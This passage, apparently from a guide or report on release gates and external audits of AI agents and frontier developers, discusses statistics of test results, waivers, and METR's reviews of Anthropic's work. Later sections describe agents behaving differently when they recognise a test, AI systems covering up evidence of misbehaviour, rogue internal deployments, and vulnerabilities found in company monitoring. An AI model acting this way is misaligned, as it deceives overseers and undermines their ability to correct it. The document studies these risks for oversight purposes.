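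AGO also estimates the probability that the new version is more than three percentage points worse than the old one. Its cautious settings send a version to a person when that probability reaches 40% and block it at 80%. Zeloni and colleagues simulated this method with tests of 20 to 200 cases and compared it with a simple gate that promotes a version unless its observed score is more than three points lower. The ranges below cover the different test sizes.

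| True change in the pass rate | Simple gate promotes | AGO (cautious) promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% to 41.8% | 22.2% to 35.1% |
| None | 56.3% to 82.1% | 51.4% to 76.2% |
| 5 points better | 76.7% to 99.8% | 71.5% to 99.4% |

The improvement is modest. Even with 200 cases, AGO promoted more than a fifth of the worse versions. With its default settings, which use a probability threshold of 50%, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of them, so it did no better than the simple gate. AGO's rule resembles the weaker of the two rules in the previous section, since it releases a version unless the test gives clear enough evidence of harm. The cautious settings also stopped or delayed up to 48.6% of unchanged versions.

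The language model that grades the answers can be unreliable too. Zeloni and colleagues used 1,200 answers with known labels to test how well two judges, both now old, spotted answers that the source documents didn't support. The cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, had an AUC of 0.603, where guessing gives 0.5, although its output was always in the right format and its explanations sounded plausible. GPT-4o reached 0.783 overall but only 0.62 on legal contracts. AGO therefore lets a judge's scores block a release only after a team has checked that judge against human labels for the same kind of work, and it requires a new check whenever the judge model changes.

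### What zero out of 300 means

The shop has direct evidence on fraud, and the gate has to decide whether it is enough. If the true fraud rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

As a quick approximation, dividing three by the number of attempts gives 1%. Version 1.4 therefore narrowly meets the shop's 1% limit with 95% confidence. With fewer than 299 attempts, even a result with no failures would not have been enough.

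Suppose the live agent handles 100,000 requests. If every request were an attempted fraud, a rate at the upper bound would mean just under 1,000 improper refunds, or about 50,000 euros at 50 euros each. If only 2% were attempted frauds, it would mean about 20 improper refunds, or 1,000 euros. Most shops could accept the second loss. Because the bound applies to each fraud attempt, not to each customer, the shop also needs to estimate how many of its customers will attempt fraud.

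The calculation also assumes the attempts are independent. If the shop wrote 30 tricks and had a model reword each one ten times, the 300 conversations may be little more informative than 30. Zero successes in 30 independent attempts leaves an upper bound of about 9.5%.

It also assumes that the test resembles real use. If it doesn't, the measured rate may be too high or too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company built some of its safety tests from cases its earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. A shop that tests with unusually clever fraudsters may overestimate its losses in the same way. But real fraudsters can try again. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. If each attempt on the refund agent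 had a 0.5% chance of working, a fraudster who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one refund. Anyone who found a reliable trick could also share it, and the rate from June would then be of little use.

### What a 94% pass rate leaves out

The pass rate on ordinary tasks has a different weakness, because it counts every failure equally. The shop can estimate the expected cost of the failures by multiplying the rate of each type by its cost and adding the results:

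expected cost = number of requests × (*p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …)

Suppose version 1.4 fails on 6% of ordinary requests, always by handing the customer to an employee, and each handover costs 5 euros. Over 100,000 requests, its failures cost 30,000 euros. A rival version fails on only 3%, but in a third of those cases it pays 50 euros to a customer who isn't owed anything. Its 1,000 wrong payments cost 50,000 euros and its 2,000 handovers cost 10,000, for a total of 60,000. Only the rival meets the 95% pass mark for release, even though its failures cost twice as much.

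The reviewer should therefore ask for the 30 failed transcripts sorted by type, with a rough cost for each. Some harms are hard to express in money, such as the distress of a customer whom the agent wrongly accuses of fraud. A gate that only compares numbers does not account for these harms unless someone adds a separate control for them. This is a good reason to have a person read a written case.

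### Who signs, and what the record contains

The team writes a case that the candidate is safe enough for its intended use, and a reviewer looks for weak points in it before someone decides whether to release the candidate. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each important decision leave a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it beforehand and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The paper is mainly about frontier AI laboratories, but the list suits the refund shop well.

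At the shop, the test engineer would sign the results, the head of customer service would sign the case for release as the agent's owner, and the head of risk would approve or refuse it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person's name on the decision, not just a committee's. They also want the case challenged by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the release. A second language model can check the case for errors, but it isn't an independent reviewer if the team chose it and wrote its instructions.

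A waiver is permission to release despite a missed control. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which describes a system for software built with AI agents, anyone may request a waiver, including an agent, but only a human can grant it. Each waiver has an owner and an expiry date, and an expired one blocks the gate until someone renews it or fixes the problem. *Engineering as Code* (2026), a proposal for engineering design, adds a list of further checks, on the view that a waiver moves the work from an automatic rule to more expensive forms of verification. If those checks fail, the approver has to reconsider. The shop's waiver for version 1.4 might look like this:

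```yaml
waiver:
  control: TASK-01
  candidate: "Refund agent 1.4, parts list c07d..."
  result: "0.94 against a mark of 0.95"
  reason: "All 30 failures ended in a handover to staff"
  requested_by: "Head of customer service"
  approved_by: "Head of risk"
  expires_on: "2026-07-15"
  follow_up: "Staff read 100 live handovers by 1 July"
  dissent: "Analyst: late-parcel tasks are too easy"
  reply_to_dissent: "Accepted; 50 harder tasks due in July"
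```

The gate should record its decision as "waived", not "passed". *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* also allows for controls that nobody may waive. The shop might make its fraud limit one of these.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a company logs an objection only after the decision, the record shows that someone heard it, but not that it could have changed anything. They would let the supervisor see who objected but keep the names out of the public summary, so that a junior employee can object without being punished for it. The summary would, however, name anyone who overrides a warning.

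An expired waiver or test result, a change to the agent or policy, or trouble in live use should trigger a new review. If the shop expects 2,000 fraud attempts and finds more than 20 improper refunds, the agent is probably doing worse than expected in the case for release, and the true number may be higher because staff won't notice every fraud. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that reviewers judge the decision by what people knew and how they responded to the warnings. Judging only by results could lead approvers to refuse every release, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

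### What frontier developers write down

The largest AI companies publish parts of this process. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability in its coming model Astra. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a gap and acted without waiting for proof of danger. By the time it published the September system card, it had concluded that Astra reached its critical level. The card describes an alignment test that could block even internal use, a period of restricted internal use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work.

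The card also has a dated change log. On 9 September, OpenAI added that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September, it corrected some scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a written case. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and whether the benefits justify the risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version, named its four authors and two separate internal reviewers. Anthropic published the internal review alongside it.

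In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, senior people had argued for and against the change. This became public because Anthropic published a review of the draft by its own model, Claude. The review also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A company's own model is hardly an independent critic, but publishing its objections is better than recording only the final rating.

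A written case can also rest on thin evidence. The evaluation organisation METR notes in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that most of Anthropic's tests of its models' autonomy had become too easy to be informative. The company's February judgement about autonomy therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

### Do gates become a formality?

People who have worked under a deadline may doubt that this review process would stop a release. The team has a launch date to meet, the approver knows the team, and a waiver takes five minutes. After a year of approvals, approvers may also find it harder to refuse a release.

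Some gates do return holds or rollbacks often. In Maiorano's case study, the tests with known questions produced a hold in 29 of 83 runs. The simulated customers produced one promotion, 13 holds and seven rollbacks in 21 runs. These figures count verdicts and don't measure how often someone kept a version from users. Only the results from the known questions fed the automatic gate, while the simulated customers' results went into reports for people to consider. The single promotion came in the last of nine runs on the same day, with a pass rate of 70% against a threshold of 70%. Maiorano credits the improvement to targeted fixes, but one standard error was over four points, so luck may have helped.

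Pauses that set back a company's own work are stronger evidence that it will act on safety concerns. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026 and kept some closed until people could review them by hand. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't comply with its new safeguards. Both companies had recently discovered serious incidents, though, so these pauses are weak evidence of how firmly they would act in an ordinary release decision.

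Anthropic's August report also shows how a control can be bypassed without anyone deciding that it should be. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant for internal use switched off the company's bioweapon filters and logging for about 50,000 contractors. This was in effect a waiver with no owner, reason or expiry date. Anthropic later searched the 133 million exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February risk report hadn't covered the platforms those contractors used, and the company has since corrected that report's rating from "very low" to "low".

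Nobody knows how typical these cases are. Ge and colleagues found that controlled experiments on agent engineering are common, while evidence from real projects and sustained operation is more limited. The objection is therefore plausible for many companies, but it is hard to tell from outside how many it applies to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a company should treat its power to stop a release as unproven until someone has used or tested it. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge rather than the number of stops, because a team that fixes problems early will need few stops. The refund shop could record that number and test the gate directly. Twice a year, someone outside the team could submit a version that should fail, such as one with the identity check removed or with a fraud result copied from an older agent. If the gate and the approver let it through,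 the shop can cancel the release before any customer uses the agent.

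## What an outside auditor can check

In an external audit, someone who doesn't work for the company examines its records, tests or claims so that other people can rely on the findings. The invented shop could hire someone to submit a faulty version of its agent to the release gate, but the shop would choose the tester, see the result first and decide who else heard about it. An external auditor should also report to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an insurer or a customer who says the agent cheated them.

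People use the word "audit" for at least four different jobs, and each needs different access.

| Job | What the auditor wants to know | Access needed | At the invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticating records | Are these the original records, and are any missing? | The evidence bundle, the signers' public keys and a log outside the company's control | Recompute the digests and ask Example Lab how many calls it billed |
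| Repeating tests | Would someone else get the same result? | The tasks, the harness and a working copy of the tested agent | Run version 1.4 again |
| Judging the argument | Does the evidence support the company's claim? | Everything the company relied on, including what it keeps from the public, and staff who can answer questions | Ask whether 300 attempts support a fraud rate below 1% |
| Searching for untested risks | What did the company not look for? | Free use of the agent, logs of live use, and time | Try to get store credit instead of a refund |

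An auditor can do one of these jobs without learning anything about the others. An auditor who confirms that the digests match hasn't shown that the fraud test was any good, and an expert who finds the argument convincing may never have checked whether the transcripts were real. "The auditor found no problems" therefore means little unless the reader knows which job the auditor did.

Evaluators call access "black-box" if they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and "white-box" if they can also examine the model's internals. The shop can show the auditor its own code and instructions, but only Example Lab could offer white-box access to Model X. An auditor probably doesn't need white-box access for an agent that pays out at most 50 euros at a time.

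### Regrading and rerunning the refund tests

Suppose a customer complains in June 2027, and an auditor reviews version 1.4's evidence bundle. Software can check the digests and signatures in minutes. To look for missing runs, the auditor should get the bill directly from Example Lab, because the shop could edit its own copy.

The auditor can then regrade some of the stored transcripts, which is much cheaper than running the agent again and doesn't require Model X. Suppose the harness wrongly passed 10 of the 470 tasks it marked as successful, so the true score was 92%. An auditor who reads 60 of the 470 transcripts at random has about a one in four chance of missing all ten mistakes. Reading about 120 reduces that chance to 5%. If the auditor finds any mistakes, the next step is to regrade all 470, which one careful person can manage with the help of software.

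Rerunning the agent tests more, including whether the team tuned it to the original tasks. Suppose the auditor writes 500 new tasks of the same kinds and version 1.4 scores 91% instead of 94%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points, so the three-point gap could easily be chance and wouldn't show that the shop had lied. The auditor's tasks may also be slightly harder, or Example Lab may have changed Model X. If Example Lab has withdrawn the model, the auditor can't rerun the agent.

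An outsider can also advise on a test before there are any results. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of the evaluation nonprofit's work, includes recommendations in 2025 on the method of OpenAI's risk experiments with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Advice at that stage is useful because the company can still change a bad test. But the adviser has then helped design the test, so someone else should probably audit it.

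### METR's review of a 16-person survey

An outside auditor can judge a developer's argument, as METR did when it reviewed the automated-R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

The survey's most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. As METR points out, the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%, so the 16 respondents' answers can't show that the chance was "very low".

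METR also criticised the survey's wording and follow-up. Staff could see from the title and opening that Anthropic was using the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question was under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers were reassuring. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But selective follow-up can bias a result even without pressure, because only one group gets a chance to reconsider.

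Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without doing all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Even a perfect survey on full automation would not have measured that kind of speedup.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

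METR could express this clearly because it gave each claim separate ratings for the information supplied, the quality of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed. An auditor of the refund agent might need to rate these separately too. If the shop's 300 fraud attempts were really 30 tricks, each worded ten ways, they would be poor support for a limit of 1%, but a year of low losses might still persuade the auditor that the agent was safe. Those losses couldn't justify releasing version 1.4 in June 2026, because nobody knew about them then. Some of METR's evidence on Opus 4.6 has the same limitation, since it appeared only after the model's release.

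#### Why there are two reviews

METR wrote two versions of this review and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. In the original, METR assessed the risk report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

The most important correction concerned a sentence in Anthropic's report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." One of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR classed this as a significant issue in the original review and dropped it from the update. The claim that METR had no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence is therefore true only of the update. METR recommends reading the original.

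METR wrote the update before the corrected report existed. It expected the report's changes to resemble those it had been told about, though not word for word, and promised another review if any difference affected its opinion. By contrast, METR (2026) could tie its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 to documents dated 11 February and 3 March. An auditor who has the file can include its digest in the review so that readers can check which text the auditor saw, but METR couldn't do this for the corrected report because the company hadn't written it yet.

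METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and the report itself both went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged evidence (METR, 2025). It's good that companies correct their mistakes, but if only the final versions survive, a later reader can't tell whether the company's first draft was sound or the reviewer had to repair it. That matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the company's next report.

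### Looking for risks that nobody tested

So far the auditor has worked on questions the company chose. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR itself chose to ask whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests and then considered whether the agents had the means to do harm, any motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment,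 but not the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down.

This pilot covered each company as a whole rather than a particular model, and METR doesn't plan to wait for a public release before running the next one. A release audit would miss a model that a company uses internally for months before selling it, or never sells. The refund shop has the same problem on a smaller scale if its staff use an unreleased agent to process real returns.

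METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with the safety organisation Redwood Research, also found new ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An audit budget should include a second visit to check the fixes, because otherwise the auditor may have only the company's word that it has dealt with the most useful findings.

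If version 1.4 resists 300 independent fraud attempts, the auditor can calculate an upper limit for the fraud rate. The auditor cannot calculate a similar limit after searching for other problems and finding none. Readers can judge that search only by how thorough it was, so the auditor should report the hours spent, the systems examined and the requests that the company refused.

### When the agent recognises the test

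Even if every check described so far succeeds, an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report raised the concern that this awareness weakens tests of whether a model will misbehave.

Training can produce the same effect even when the transcript shows no sign of conscious recognition. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has simply trained its models to do well on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as people intend.

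Suppose every order number in the shop's sandbox begins with "TEST", and Model X has learned to act more cautiously when that kind of label appears. The agent refuses all 300 fraudsters. The transcripts are genuine, the signatures are valid, and protected hardware would correctly attest a score of zero. An auditor who reran the test would also get zero, because the order numbers would still begin with "TEST", and the repeat would make people more confident in a misleading result.

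The auditor could instead run the 300 attempts in two forms, one with the original order numbers and one with numbers in the live shop's style. Suppose the agent pays no fraudsters in the first form and nine in the second. If the order numbers made no difference, each payment would have been equally likely to occur in either form, so the chance of all nine occurring in the second would be about 1 in 500 (½⁹).

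That would be strong evidence that the label matters, but not that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. Perhaps the order-lookup tool couldn't read the "TEST" numbers, so the agent never got far enough to issue a refund. The transcripts should show whether that happened. If the two forms gave the same result, the auditor still couldn't rule out that the agent recognized the test, because other clues might remain, such as unusually tidy complaints from a customer played by a language model.

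Logs of live use are a better comparison, since they show what the agent did when customers' money was at stake. The auditor could replay fraud attempts that worked in the live shop in the sandbox. If the agent refuses them many times in a row, something about the sandbox is changing its behaviour. But the shop may have deleted the logs before the auditor arrives, and the EU requirement to keep them probably doesn't apply to a refund agent. The shop should decide before release which live conversations to keep for this purpose and how to remove customers' personal details.

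Access to the model's reasoning helps an auditor find remarks to investigate, such as "this looks like a test". But the agent may react to the label without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that the label had no effect. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

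### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who receives a finished report can judge only what the company chose to put in it. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), said that they could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about those models, talk directly to staff and report incidents.

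*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, but METR may disclose the removal and whether the removed material was important to its conclusions.

These terms differ from those of METR's earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days after the announcement, but METR had agreed to do the review before then. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

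| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What companies could do to the publication | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of automated R&D, February report | The report, further documents and answers to questions | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Redact their own information, or leave the pilot silently before approving its use | Some redactions, few of which METR considered important |
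| Review of misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Veto or redact | No redactions |
| Assessment of AI research speed, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The right to veto is a serious restriction because it lets the company suppress an entire review. Yet Anthropic redacted nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, and redacted heavily in the assessment for which METR had the deepest access. One likely reason is that an evaluator who sees only a report has little confidential information to reveal. To know how much of the evidence is public, a reader has to check both the contract and what the company removed.

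#### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

The November assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

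The main measurement gives 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The result therefore depends a good deal on METR's choices as well as the data. Outsiders could normally test those choices by trying others, but here they can't see some of the key measurements, the estimates of progress in algorithms, or the details of forecasts and bottlenecks.

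METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Listing the evidence it couldn't discuss is much better than silently leaving it out, and is the closest thing in this field to numbering every test run. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Without this disclosure, a reader might have assumed that METR had looked and found nothing worth reporting.

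### Should the evidence be public?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the best compromise is to give evaluators deep access but limit what they publish. The company says some information about its safety work could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators who see this information in confidence and publish reasoned conclusions can come close to knowing what the company knows without making it public.

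Anthropic's concern about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but each organisation with access to a company's secrets gives attackers another target.

Some information has also become public only because of confidential access. Anthropic's public August report described a large speed-up in research from AI that fell short of doubling the pace. The confidential version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator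 implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor could not have found this by checking digests or by reading the public report carefully. METR was able to publish the disagreement, though not everything it was based on.

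Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this isn't enough. An auditor normally compares a company's conduct with a standard. For the risk that people lose control of AI, there are no settled standards or methods of measurement, and most of the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, as scientists do. Readers would have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement on every difficult question.

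Publication would also help competing companies learn about one another's safety methods. They rarely share technical details in private, for social and legal reasons, so they rely mainly on what each publishes. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards. People could also assess the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and cite its favourable verdict. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and says that METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face left out the prompts and code it used.

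The November assessment strongly supports Cotra's view. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Other experts need to see evidence like this more than they need to see a routine calculation, because they may interpret it differently. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason to withhold the material, given how worried Anthropic says it is about the pace of AI, but the public can't check the main conclusion without it.

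For the refund agent, a confidential audit would work much better. The claim is precise (a fraud rate of at most 1%), the statistics are standard, and only the exact wording of the fraud attempts needs to stay secret. The auditor can publish the number of attempts, the kinds of trick, the grading rule and the number of successes. A reader could then dispute whether the tricks were varied enough without learning how to carry one out.

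### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no power over the company that Anthropic couldn't take away. The article responded to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

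Gyges relies largely on METR's own disclosures for evidence of its closeness to AI companies. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at these companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. The law holds accountants to a stricter standard. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if the same rules applied.

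Later disclosures support part of this. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models, mostly for analysing data. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

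That last pressure has already affected what METR publishes. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR says it let companies leave silently and was slower to object to redactions partly because it needed good relations with them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful author might drop weak, marginal claims anyway. But comparisons would have been useful to readers, and a regulator with legal powers would have had less reason to avoid them.

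The staffing objection is also fair. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is roughly half a year of work for one person, which isn't much for examining a company of Anthropic's size. METR has the money to grow. In August 2026, two days after the assessment began, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture also each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That investment would address the shortage of people but could make the independence problem worse. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, and that there is no settled system for funding them.

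Gyges's argument is weaker on how METR has used what independence it has. METR told readers that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's models of 15 July might have crossed a warning threshold, and that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment. A captured reviewer would probably have been less critical. The facts about staffing and friendships also don't establish that presenting METR as a meaningful check is an attempt to evade oversight, which is how Gyges says it looks.

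The argument about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors get their powers from law, so a bank can't dismiss them after an unwelcome finding. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't hold up a release, and its access depends on the company's consent. In an earlier clarification, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Voluntary reviews have also taken place mostly while both sides agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows whether a company would keep the same terms if its evaluator were about to conclude that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

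### Who can insist on an audit?

In the United States, AI companies' main proposals in 2026 have been promises to give outsiders access. Amodei suggested in September that every frontier AI company should give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished product. Anthropic said it would start without waiting for the others. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

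A company can keep a pledge to work with an outside evaluator by handing a finished report to a friendly consultant, or by giving a critical evaluator office space and access to its training records. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The reports that California's SB 53 requires let readers compare how companies use outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by saying that outside evaluators played a small role.

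A useful audit requirement would therefore specify the auditor's job, access and right to publish, who chooses and pays the auditor, and what happens if the auditor finds a serious problem. If the company can make all those choices, it may satisfy the requirement with the least demanding of the four jobs, authenticating the company's records.

The refund shop's auditor will depend on contracts, because frontier developers' pledges do little for the shop. The shop can give the auditor its own files at any time, but Example Lab's terms may forbid outsiders from testing Model X, as the terms the law school nearly signed would have. If the shop wants someone to be able to rerun version 1.4 next year, it should get Example Lab's permission before the release, along with a promise to keep that version of the model available.
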